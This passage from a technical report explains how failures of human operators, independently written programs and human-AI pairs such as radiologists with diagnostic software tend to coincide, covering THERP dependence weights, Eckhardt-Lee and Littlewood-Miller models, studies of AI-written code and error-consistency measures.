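The second action succeeds only if neither the ordinary source of error nor any added source makes it fail. For example, with an individual HEP of 0.01 and invented impact values of 0.05 and 0.1, its probability of failure is about 0.154.

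With a single impact value, as in the screening step, the formula becomes Pd + (1 − Pd)P2, which is THERP's equation with Pd in place of *a*. But the analyst now has to name the mechanism behind each part of the weight, so others can dispute that mechanism or remove it. For instance, if both actions share a misleading procedure, the plant can rewrite it.

In the detailed calculation, the analyst describes the second action again as people would face it after the first failure, with any additional tasks, worse conditions or less time, and recalculates its HEP from scratch instead of using the weights. This takes much more information. The analyst must also have used the NRC's companion method, IDHEAS-ECA, for the individual HEPs, or know enough to recreate them with it.

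Kichline and colleagues consider only increases in the probability of failure. They note that current practice gives no credit for an earlier success, although THERP has equations for that case. They also treat events as ordered pairs, so if two actions happen at the same time, the analyst has to assume one came first.

Some researchers go further and model the causes directly with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, criticise the usual practice of estimating individual HEPs first and adjusting them for dependence afterwards. In their network, a failure can affect the next action's HEP by changing the conditions, for example by raising stress, or by providing evidence of an existing condition, such as a bad procedure.

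A first failure can greatly raise the estimated chance of a second, even if it has no effect on the second action, because it is evidence about conditions the two actions share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a procedure is bad, and that each of two actions fails 20% of the time with a bad procedure and 1% of the time with a good one. Each action then has a 2.9% chance of failing. Once the first has failed, the probability that the procedure is bad rises from 10% to 69%, and the second action's chance of failing rises to 14.1%. In THERP's terms, *a* is about 0.12, between low and moderate dependence. Similarly, a success is evidence that the procedure is good, so it lowers the second action's chance of failing. In a case study of operators opening relief valves by hand, Cheng and colleagues found a lower HEP for the later action when the earlier one had succeeded.

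### Minimum values for joint failure

Even a careful analysis can miss causes of dependence, so some analysts set a minimum for the joint HEP, the probability that all the human actions in a sequence fail. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace the practice to NRC guidance that suggested a value no lower than about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower one. The rationale was that events analysts don't usually model, such as a heart attack, are hard to rule out. Some later documents lowered the minimum to 1 in a million.

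For three actions with HEPs of 0.001 each, the suggested minimum is 10,000 times the product of the HEPs and about four times the result under low dependence. It would therefore override the result of an analysis that had already made a modest correction for dependence.

Presley and colleagues explain why a minimum appeals to reviewers. The methods for assessing dependence vary in quality across the industry, so a low number may simply reflect a poor analysis. A combination assigned a very low probability can also disappear from the results, which hides the assumption behind it. And the models don't represent some influences, including an organisation's safety culture. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at operating plants, most of which involved between 6 and 12 small failures, none of them significant alone.

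They also explain how a minimum can distort a study. Suppose two accident sequences involve the same first two human failures and differ only in the third, and the analyst raises the joint HEP of each to a minimum of 1 in 100,000. Adding them gives 2 in 100,000. But if the minimum represents the chance that one crew member has a heart attack, which would cause both sequences, the correct total is still 1 in 100,000. A minimum also hides the difference between a sequence with two or three chances of recovery and one with four or five, and doesn't show what to improve at the plant.

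Presley and colleagues suggest that the original guidance may have intended the figure as a trigger for further review, though many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit. Using it as a trigger seems sensible, because a claimed joint HEP of one in a billion reflects the assumption of independence more than the operators' reliability and should be checked.

### Estimating the degree of dependence from data

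Yang and Park point out that the weights of 5%, 14.3% and 50% have no documented empirical basis, and that Swain and Guttmann, in the handbook, recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have nonetheless used them unchanged for over four decades. In the draft, Swain and Guttmann made a modest claim for their error probabilities, describing them as adequate for comparing the relative merits of different arrangements within a plant and for gross comparisons among plants.

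Yang and Park try to estimate *a* from experiments. They need two counts: *w*, the number of trials in which the first action failed, and *m*, the number in which both actions failed. The observed conditional probability is m/w. Setting it equal to a + (1 − a)k and solving for *a* gives

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

If the result is negative, they set it to zero, so the estimator cannot register negative dependence.

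The data come from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory that uses simplified simulators. Yang and Park analysed student operators, because professionals rarely made errors on a simulator this simple. The students raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power by following a written procedure. Yang and Park identified eleven important actions in the procedure and published estimates for eight pairs of them.

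| Procedure steps | Trials | Both actions failed | First action's failure rate | Estimated *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.33 | 19.9% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 24.9% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 1 | 0.13 | 50.0% |
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 2 | 0.25 | 53.3% |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.13 | 53.3% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 100% |
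| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | 100% |

All eight estimates are above THERP's value for moderate dependence, and both estimates of 100% are for consecutive steps in the procedure, which fits the idea that closeness raises dependence. But the estimates are based on very few failures. The estimate of complete dependence for steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 is based on one student, who failed at both actions. For steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, five students failed at the first action and one of them failed at the second, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 72%.

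Yang and Park conclude from the wide spread that a single level cannot represent the dependence between human actions. They may be right, but these eight pairs don't establish it, because a common value of around 50% could easily produce a similar spread by chance. Every pair in the table also has at least one joint failure. A pair without one would have an estimate of zero, so the range from 20% to 100% applies only to pairs that failed together, not to pairs in general.

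The estimates also depend on an assumed *k* of 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal value for an action. Yang and Park could not take *k* from the experiment, because earlier actions might have influenced every error they observed. The students failed at the first action of each pair between 6% and 33% of the time, so a basic HEP of 0.001 looks very optimistic for them. If *k* is too low, the formula counts ordinary mistakes as dependence. With a *k* of 0.1, the lowest estimate in the table would fall from 19.9% to 11.1%, and with a *k* of 0.2 it would be zero. The two estimates of 100% would not change, since the formula gives 100% whenever every failure at the first action is followed by a failure at the second.

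Yang and Park then used regression to test whether six features that the two actions in a pair might share predict *a*. Dependence was lower when the actions involved different areas of the control display, different types of task or different types of error. It was higher when they involved different kinds of mental activity, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on the diagnosis are parts of one continuous task. Whether the two steps were on the same page of the procedure or involved the same type of component made no significant difference.

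The regression must include many more pairs than the eight in the table. With eight pairs and six factors, the coefficient for display area would have a p-value of about 0.27. Yang and Park report 0.030, which would fit a dataset of about 45 pairs. They don't list the other pairs, so readers can't check how many had no joint failures. The six factors together explain 36.5% of the variation in *a*. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and plan to add more data and a better estimate of *k*.

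## What happens when some cases are hard for both?

An analyst using THERP chooses a weight for each pair of actions, and that weight stays the same however hard the case is. Software engineers instead explained why independently written programs failed on the same inputs by treating some inputs as harder than others.

Running two copies of a program doesn't protect against a programming mistake, because both copies contain it. Some designers of safety-critical systems therefore had separate teams write different versions from the same specification, and compared the outputs. This works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input. In a paper published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. They collected 27 versions of one program, ran each on a million test cases and recorded which cases it got wrong. Versions failed together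 more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe in *Modelling software design diversity* as overwhelming evidence against independence.

Knight and Leveson also found that groups of three versions that took a majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average gain did not show how reliable any particular group was.

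### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. They imagined the population of all programs that people might write to a given specification, with some more likely to be written than others. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on case x.

1. Fix one case, x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on it with probability θ(x) × θ(x). On this one case, their failures are independent.
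2. Now let the case vary. The probability that one program fails on a random case is the mean of θ, written E[θ]. The probability that both fail is the mean of the squares, E[θ²].
3. The mean of the squares always equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is what multiplying the two failure rates gives. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Even perfectly separate teams will therefore produce programs that fail together more often than the product suggests. Dividing by E[θ] gives the conditional probability:

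P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

The first program's failure is evidence that the case is hard, just as an operator's failure can be evidence of a bad procedure. The failure itself has no effect on the second program.

Littlewood and colleagues give a small invented example. A program receives one input 99% of the time, and no version ever fails on it. The other 1% consists of four inputs with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A random version fails 0.58% of the time, so if versions failed independently, two would both fail on about 3 inputs in 100,000. They actually both fail on 370 in 100,000. Once one version has failed, the input cannot be the easy one, and the other version fails with a probability of 64%.

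### Littlewood and Miller's model

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is equally hard for the other. That is too pessimistic for a person and an AI, which may find different things hard. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs developed by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

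P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

As with the laboratory hazards, suppose each case is either easy for both an AI and a person who doesn't see its answers, or hard for both. Their errors are independent within each class. This time only 10% of cases are hard.

| Class of case | Share of cases | AI wrong | Person wrong | Both wrong |
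|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| All cases | 100% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.09% |

Multiplying the AI's average error rate, 5.8%, by the person's, 9.5%, gives a joint failure rate of 0.55%. The true rate is 2.09%, almost four times as high, and the difference of 1.54 percentage points is the covariance between their errors. Hard cases are only a tenth of the total but account for 69% of the AI's errors and 96% of the joint failures. The person is wrong on 36% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

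If the AI is unchanged and the person's average error rate stays at 9.5%, but she is wrong on 10% of the cases that are easy for the AI and only 5% of those that are hard for it, joint failure falls to 0.38%, which is lower than the product of their average error rates. Littlewood and Miller's result is attractive because it shows that two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in another, rather contrived, set. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming in advance that it would be negative for a real system.

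Making the AI's errors less dependent on the person's can increase joint failure if it also makes the AI less accurate. In the two-class example, an AI that was wrong on 25% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones would make errors independent of the person's, but joint failure would rise to 2.4% because the AI would be wrong much more often.

### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Three studies from 2026 apply these ideas to programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) stay closest to the original experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave five coding agents, AI systems that write and revise software, Knight and Leveson's specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They made 69 attempts by varying the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of these produced a program that passed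 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap because one very unreliable program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others make up about three quarters of the 115. Among the Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues found 419 shared failures, while about 5 would be expected under independence.

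Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. Part of the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The published totals fit 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, those inputs had a difficulty of about 0.38 and nearly all the others had a difficulty close to zero. For this mistake alone, two programs picked at random would both fail on about 57 inputs in a million, whereas multiplying their average failure rates gives about 1 in 40 million.

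Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but it did not help on any of those 419 inputs where two of the group's members shared the mistake.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 224 small programming-contest problems instead of one specification. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary test inputs, and about 72% did on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have given if the programs had failed independently, or 24% if all five came from the same model.

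The chance level assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any test in the group. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect more overlap than this when some tests are harder than others, so the excess doesn't necessarily mean that the models share peculiar habits. Programs from the same model overlap more than programs from different models, and this is better evidence of shared habits because both comparisons use the same problems.

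Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs written by people with programs written by language models. Theirs is the closest of the three to a human-AI comparison. The human programs were submissions to a programming website, written before language models were in common use. The researchers counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same test.

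On one task, which takes two numbers as input, 3,725 of the 5,000 tests were hard for people and easy for the commercial models. About 43% of the human programs failed on each of these tests, compared with about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so many programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The difficulty functions differed so much that some human-AI pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

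Results on the other tasks were less favourable. On one, among programs that failed on 1 test in 100,000 on average, pairing two human-written programs cut failures by a factor of 212, pairing two AI-written programs by 119, and pairing one of each by 407. Mixed pairs were clearly the best, but if the programs had failed independently, pairing would have cut failures by a factor of 100,000. Almeida and colleagues caution that a single remaining fault can dominate the figures for such reliable programs.

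### From programs to people

This mathematics also applies outside software, because it requires only that cases differ in difficulty and that neither party affects the other. A person and an AI that judge the same scans separately meet both conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite later work that extends the models to failures in other kinds of system.

An AI already in use is one fixed program, not a random draw from a population. If it is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same case, its probability of error on any case is either 0 or 1. Let *q* be the AI's error rate, *p* the person's overall error rate, and *r* the person's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong. Joint failure is then q × r, while the product rule gives q × p, and the covariance is the difference:

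Cov = q × (r − p)

The covariance is the AI's error rate multiplied by how much higher the person's error rate is on cases the AI gets wrong than on all cases. For the radiologist who read 1,000 scans without advice, it is 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.02. Adding the product of the two overall error rates, 0.01, gives 0.03, which matches the 30 scans that she and the AI both got wrong.

So for a fixed AI, one additional number, *r*, is enough, and we don't need to estimate the difficulty of every case. Dividing cases into easy and hard can mislead, because the hard class may itself be mixed. In the two-class example, the person is wrong on 50% of hard cases. If she is wrong on 80% of the hard cases that the AI gets wrong and 30% of those it gets right, her average is still 50%, but the joint failure rate rises from 2.1% to 3.3%.

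A program that fails on an input will normally fail on it again, whereas a radiologist may miss a faint cancer on Monday and notice it on Tuesday. Her difficulty function therefore gives a probability of error for each case, even though she is only one person. If a bad day raises her error rate by the same amount on every case, *p* and *r* rise together and the covariance doesn't change. Joint failures increase only because she makes more errors. The increase is larger if the cause of her extra errors also affects the AI, as a faulty scanner might.

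Radiologists also differ from one another. A difficulty function averaged over many radiologists predicts how often the AI and a randomly chosen radiologist will both fail on a case, but a particular radiologist may fail together with the AI much more or less often than that. Knight and Leveson's groups of three presented the same problem.

The largest difference is that a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs exchanged no information. For a deterministic AI, the equation above still holds if *p* and *r* are the reviewer's error rates when she sees the advice. In the example of 1,000 scans these are 0.078 and 0.6, so the covariance rises from 0.02 to 0.052. Her "difficulty function" now combines the difficulty of the image with the effect of the advice, and it could change if the hospital bought different software. Predicting this function requires a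 model of how advice affects her decisions.

### Two models of a radiologist and her software

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) tried to apply this theory to software that marks suspicious places on mammograms. It considered only patients who had cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

Their parallel model assumes a second read, as the software's makers intended, in which the marks only draw the radiologist's attention to places she had overlooked. The software and the radiologist thus act as two separate detectors, and a cancer escapes detection only if both miss it:

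P(detection fails) = P(software misses) × P(radiologist misses) + covariance

Even if the radiologist or the software finds the suspicious area, the radiologist still has to recognize, without the software's help, that it may be cancer.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that real readers would fit this model. Readers may not detect and judge in two separate steps, so researchers cannot easily measure how often each step fails. They may judge an area differently depending on whether they or the software noticed it. The software's presence may also change how carefully they search, which would make data from unaided reading a poor guide to aided reading. The instructions tell readers to look at the images first, but nothing forces them to, and they might consult the marks earlier without realising it. Strigini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to estimate the covariance.

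They therefore proposed a sequential model, in which the software acts first and the radiologist then decides with its output in view. For each class of case,

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails) + P(human fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds)

This equation requires no assumption about how the marks affect the radiologist, because the two conditional probabilities already include any effect. Researchers therefore have to measure both probabilities while radiologists are using the software. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented numbers that they consider realistic in scale.

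| Class of cancer | Share in trial | Share in practice | Machine fails | Human fails if machine fails | Human fails if machine succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

With this mix, radiologists miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice, only because difficult cancers are rarer in practice. The share of cancers that both the radiologist and the software miss falls proportionally more, from 8.4% to 4.8%. Over all cancers, the probability that the radiologist misses a cancer when the software misses it falls from 61% to 46%, although neither has changed. A clinic with a different mix of cases therefore can't use the trial's overall conditional error rate, but it can use the rates for each class if the cases within a class are similar enough.

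Strigini and colleagues then ask which improvement to the software would help most. Suppose its designers could make it fail one tenth as often, but only on one class of cancer.

| Cancers missed by the radiologist | Trial | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 19.8% | 17.1% |

Improving the software on easy cancers barely reduces the number of missed cancers, even though easy cancers make up 90% of those seen in practice. On easy cancers, the radiologist fails 18% of the time when the software fails and 14% when it succeeds, a gap of only 4 percentage points. On difficult cancers the gap is 50 points, so avoiding a software failure there does much more to prevent a miss. Even with perfect software, radiologists would miss 16.6% of cancers in practice, because they sometimes fail when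 the software has marked the right place.

These predictions assume that the radiologists' conditional error rates stay the same, but as they use the software, radiologists may become complacent about it or get better at spotting its failures. They may also behave differently in a trial than in screening, where under 1% of the women have cancer and cancers are far less common than in a trial. Strigini and colleagues therefore trust the model more for small changes than for large ones. They add that radiologists may be slow to notice an improvement of this kind, since they rarely see a cancer that the software has missed.

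Strigini and colleagues point out that the gap between the two conditional probabilities may not measure the software's influence. If a class contains some cancers that both the radiologist and the software tend to catch and others that both tend to miss, there will be a gap even if the radiologist ignores the software. In the example of 1,000 scans, the gap was already 22 points when the radiologist read without advice.

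### Comparing the AI's own errors with planted ones

Ghanem, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Littlewood and Miller's equation to an AI that writes software and a reviewer, human or machine, that checks it. The covariance is then between the AI's probability of introducing a flaw in a given situation and the reviewer's probability of missing it. Ghanem also defines a coincident-failure ratio:

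ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently of the AI

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A ratio above 1 means the AI tends to make the mistakes this reviewer is bad at catching, and a ratio below 1 means it tends to make the mistakes she is good at catching.

When the reviewer sees advice, a researcher can plant wrong advice instead of a flaw, attaching it to cases chosen without regard to their difficulty, much as Lyell and colleagues did with their prescribing alerts. Suppose the radiologist follows the wrong advice in 60% of the cases where the AI made the mistake itself and 45% of the cases where the mistake was planted, a ratio of 1.33. She saw wrong advice in both sets of cases, so the higher rate suggests that the AI's own mistakes fall on harder cases. The planted advice might also have been less convincing, which the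 researcher would need to rule out.

The two miss rates need to appear beside the ratio, because the ratio doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who approves everything misses all of the AI's errors and all of the planted ones, so her ratio is exactly 1.

Ghanem predicts that a human reviewer's ratio will be higher if she sees the AI's verdict before recording her own judgment rather than after. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* contains no experiment that tests this, and Ghanem calls the existing support indirect. The proposed method is to calculate the ratio separately for each type of flaw, with a confidence interval, and to measure it again whenever the model changes. Separate ratios matter because a reviewer's errors may be independent of the AI's for one type of flaw, such as memory bugs in code, but strongly correlated with them for another, such as mistakes about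 who has permission to do what.

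## Do people and machine-learning classifiers err on the same cases?

When a person and an AI judge the same cases separately, neither can influence the other, so any overlap between their errors comes from shared difficulty. This overlap is simpler to measure than the coincident-failure ratio because researchers only need to record which cases the person and the AI each got wrong, without planting any errors. Most published measurements show more overlap than chance would produce, but the amount varies widely, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

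### Three measures of overlap

In the example of 1,000 scans, the unaided radiologist and the AI were each wrong on 100 scans, including 30 that both got wrong. So the rest of the table is 70 scans that only the radiologist got wrong, 70 that only the AI got wrong, and 830 that both got right.

| | Radiologist wrong | Radiologist right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| AI right | 70 | 830 | 900 |
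| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The radiologist errs on 30 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, a conditional error rate of 0.30. This rate directly measures how weak a check the radiologist is on this AI. The correlation between their errors is 0.22, which is the covariance (0.02) divided by the product of the two standard deviations (0.09).

Research comparing people with image classifiers mostly uses a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for this purpose. It starts from the share of cases on which the two are both right or both wrong, here 86%. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so chance alone gives 82%. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

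κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is correct instead of to the answers themselves. A kappa of 0 means the two raters' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases.

Kappa and the correlation are both 0.22 here because the two error rates are equal. If the AI's error rate is *p* and the person's is *k*, each measure divides the covariance by an average of p(1 − k) and (1 − p)k. Kappa uses the ordinary average and the correlation uses the geometric mean. The geometric mean is smaller when *p* and *k* differ, so kappa is then closer to zero than the correlation.

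### How the correlation relates to THERP's weight

THERP's equation gives the conditional error rate as *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. With a conditional rate of 0.30 and *k* = 0.1, *a* is 0.2/0.9, which is 0.22 again. The correlation, kappa and *a* are always equal when the two error rates are the same.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a classifier copies another's response with some probability and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, kappa equals the probability of copying. We can read *a* the same way. The unaided radiologist copies nothing, but some cases are hard for both the radiologist and the AI, which has produced the same table as copying 22% of the AI's results would have.

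When the error rates differ, the three measures separate. The covariance is p × a(1 − k), and dividing it by the standard deviations gives

ρ = a √( p(1 − k) / ((1 − p)k) )

Here *k* is the person's overall unaided error rate, not her error rate on the occasions when she doesn't copy.

The next table keeps the correlation at 0.22 and changes the error rates.

| AI wrong | Person wrong | Correlation | Kappa | *a* | Person wrong when AI is wrong |
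|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 76% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 8% |

If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases and the person on 10%, a correlation of 0.22 between their errors means she misses about three quarters of the AI's errors. The correlation could not exceed 0.30 even if she missed all of them. An analyst who used a published correlation of 0.22 as *a* would estimate that she misses 30% of the AI's errors, and the estimated joint failure rate would be less than half the true one.

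The last two rows have the same correlation and kappa, but the person catches 24% of the AI's errors in one and 92% in the other. Both measures treat the person and the AI symmetrically, whereas the person's job is to catch the AI's errors. A study that reports kappa or the correlation instead of the conditional error rate therefore also has to report both parties' error rates, so that readers can calculate the conditional rate themselves.

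### Why kappa can mislead

Geirhos and colleagues derive limits on kappa from the two accuracies. The share of cases on which both are right or both wrong cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between their accuracies. With error rates of 1% and 10%, kappa therefore cannot exceed 0.17. A kappa of 0.15 would be close to that maximum, even though it would look like weak overlap.

Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing test images so that people get half of them right. Kappa then equals the copying probability, whatever the model's accuracy. This is a sensible way to compare many models with people, but it is less useful for estimating a joint failure rate. Radiologists don't get half of their screening cases wrong, and a test set that hard would have a different mix of cases, which would change the overlap in errors.

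Small samples also make estimates of kappa imprecise. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. For real data, they recommend bootstrapping: drawing cases at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculating kappa many times to see how much it varies. When they reanalysed well-known benchmarks this way, the general difference between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

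Samples are especially uninformative when errors are rare. If one party makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is zero. An AI that is wrong on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making no errors in a sample of 100, and kappa would then be zero however much the AI's errors overlap with the person's in the long run. Klein and colleagues found that this biases estimates downwards when accuracy is very high or very low and there are few cases.

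The precision of the conditional error rate depends on the number of cases the AI got wrong, not on the total number of cases. When the radiologist shares 30 of the AI's 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%. If the study had used 100 scans instead of 1,000, and the radiologist had shared 3 of the AI's 10 errors, the interval would run from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide to be much use.

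### Both wrong, or wrong in the same way

If a person calls a picture of a wolf a dog and the AI calls it a bear, error consistency counts this as a shared error. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object that this overstates how similar two decision makers are. Two that were wrong on the same half of the pictures would have a kappa of 1 even if they never gave the same wrong answer.

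Goel and colleagues propose a measure that counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match. It can also use the probability a model gives to each option, so that two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as completely different. For questions with only two options, two wrong answers always match, so without the probabilities the measure reduces to error consistency.

Whether to count every case where the person and the classifier are both wrong, or only those where they give the same wrong answer, depends on how their answers are used. If the person's decision is final, every such case is a joint failure. But if someone reviews every disagreement, wrong answers of "dog" and "bear" would prompt a second look, whereas two wrong answers of "dog" would not. A hospital that sends disagreements to a second radiologist would therefore want to know how often the first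 radiologist and the AI give the same wrong answer.

### Measurements on everyday pictures

Geirhos and colleagues used experiments in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. They compared the people's answers with those of 16 standard image-recognition networks. In one experiment, ten people and the networks judged 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The right answer was the object that supplied the shape.

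The average kappa between two people on these pictures was 0.331. It was only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network, but 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks probably use very different strategies.

That may well be right, but a kappa of 0.068 is a poor guide to how well a person would check a useful AI. People were right on about 78% of these pictures and ResNet-50 on 18%, so kappa for a person of average accuracy could not exceed about 0.12. At a kappa of 0.068, that person would be wrong on about 25% of the pictures the network gets wrong, compared with 22.5% of all pictures. Even if the network also got wrong every picture the person did, the 25% would rise only to 27%, because the network is wrong on 82% of the pictures.

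Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared people with more accurate models in *LAION-C*. They distorted photographs in six artificial ways, such as covering them with geometric shapes or rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures. Nineteen people each classified 600 distorted pictures. The average person was right on 47% of them, close to the 50% that Klein and colleagues recommend. The best of the 58 vision models was right on 67.5%.

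The paper's main text gives the human-model kappas as 0 to 0.4, but a figure caption gives them as 0.15 to 0.45. For a person of average accuracy and a model as accurate as the best one, a kappa of 0.15 would mean that the person is wrong on about 65% of the pictures the model gets wrong, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean 88%. The person is wrong on 53% of all pictures, so both figures are well above what we would expect if the errors were independent.

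Much of this overlap may come from the experiment's design. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths, from nearly harmless to nearly impossible, and they appear to calculate kappa over all the human responses together. Suppose a person and a model were each wrong on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pictures at the five strengths, and their errors were independent at each strength. Kappa over all the pictures would still be 0.32, because both would err more often on the more distorted pictures. This shared difficulty would cause real joint failures if such pictures turned up in practice, but the size of kappa depends on how many easy and hard pictures the researchers included.

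### A person or a second classifier

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared human annotators with thirteen classifiers on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the classifiers on 40,000 other pictures using human annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones. The classifiers were right on 84.5% to 90.0% of the test pictures, and individual annotators on about 82%.

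Liu and colleagues report how often at least one member of a pair was right. Subtracting this from 100% gives how often both were wrong. The table shows results for a classifier they trained in the standard way, which was wrong on 15% of pictures. For the second classifier, they chose the partner that gave the largest gain.

| Paired with the standard classifier | Wrong on all pictures | Wrong when the classifier is wrong | Correlation |
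|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 18% | 28% | 0.11 |
| Majority of three annotators | 9% | 19% | 0.15 |
| A second classifier | 10% | 51% | 0.57 |

The annotator made almost twice as many errors as the second classifier but was much better at catching the standard classifier's mistakes. The annotator was right on 72% of the pictures the standard classifier got wrong, compared with 49% for the second classifier. Liu and colleagues also found that classifiers still resembled one another when they were trained on different annotators' labels or built on different network designs, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from either choice alone.

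A majority vote of three annotators cut the human error rate in half but raised the correlation between human and AI errors from 0.11 to 0.15. A vote removes slips that only one person makes and leaves errors on pictures that most people find hard. An annotator working quickly through thousands of pictures presumably makes many slips unrelated to the AI's errors. A careful expert makes fewer such slips, so her remaining errors may overlap more with the AI's. If so, low correlations from casual annotators would be a poor guide to the correlations for expert reviewers, even though the experts would catch more of the AI's errors.

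### Measurements with clinicians

Campagner and colleagues recorded endoscopists' judgments before the endoscopists saw the AI's advice. These first judgments were wrong on about 23% of all readings and about 48% of those the AI got wrong, which gives a correlation of about 0.36 and an *a* of about 0.33, between THERP's moderate and high levels. Shi and colleagues' figure for small committees on oversight tasks is similar, at 0.41. The orthopaedists in Campagner and colleagues' paper had a correlation close to zero, though on only 12 images. A single default for human-AI overlap would therefore be badly wrong for some tasks.

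*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed 656 images of skin lesions. Two dermatologists and two AI models had judged whether each lesion was malignant, and a biopsy gave the true answer. Both dermatologists were right on 356 images and both were wrong on 155. These counts imply a kappa of just over 0.5 between the dermatologists, so the second would have been far from an independent check on the first.

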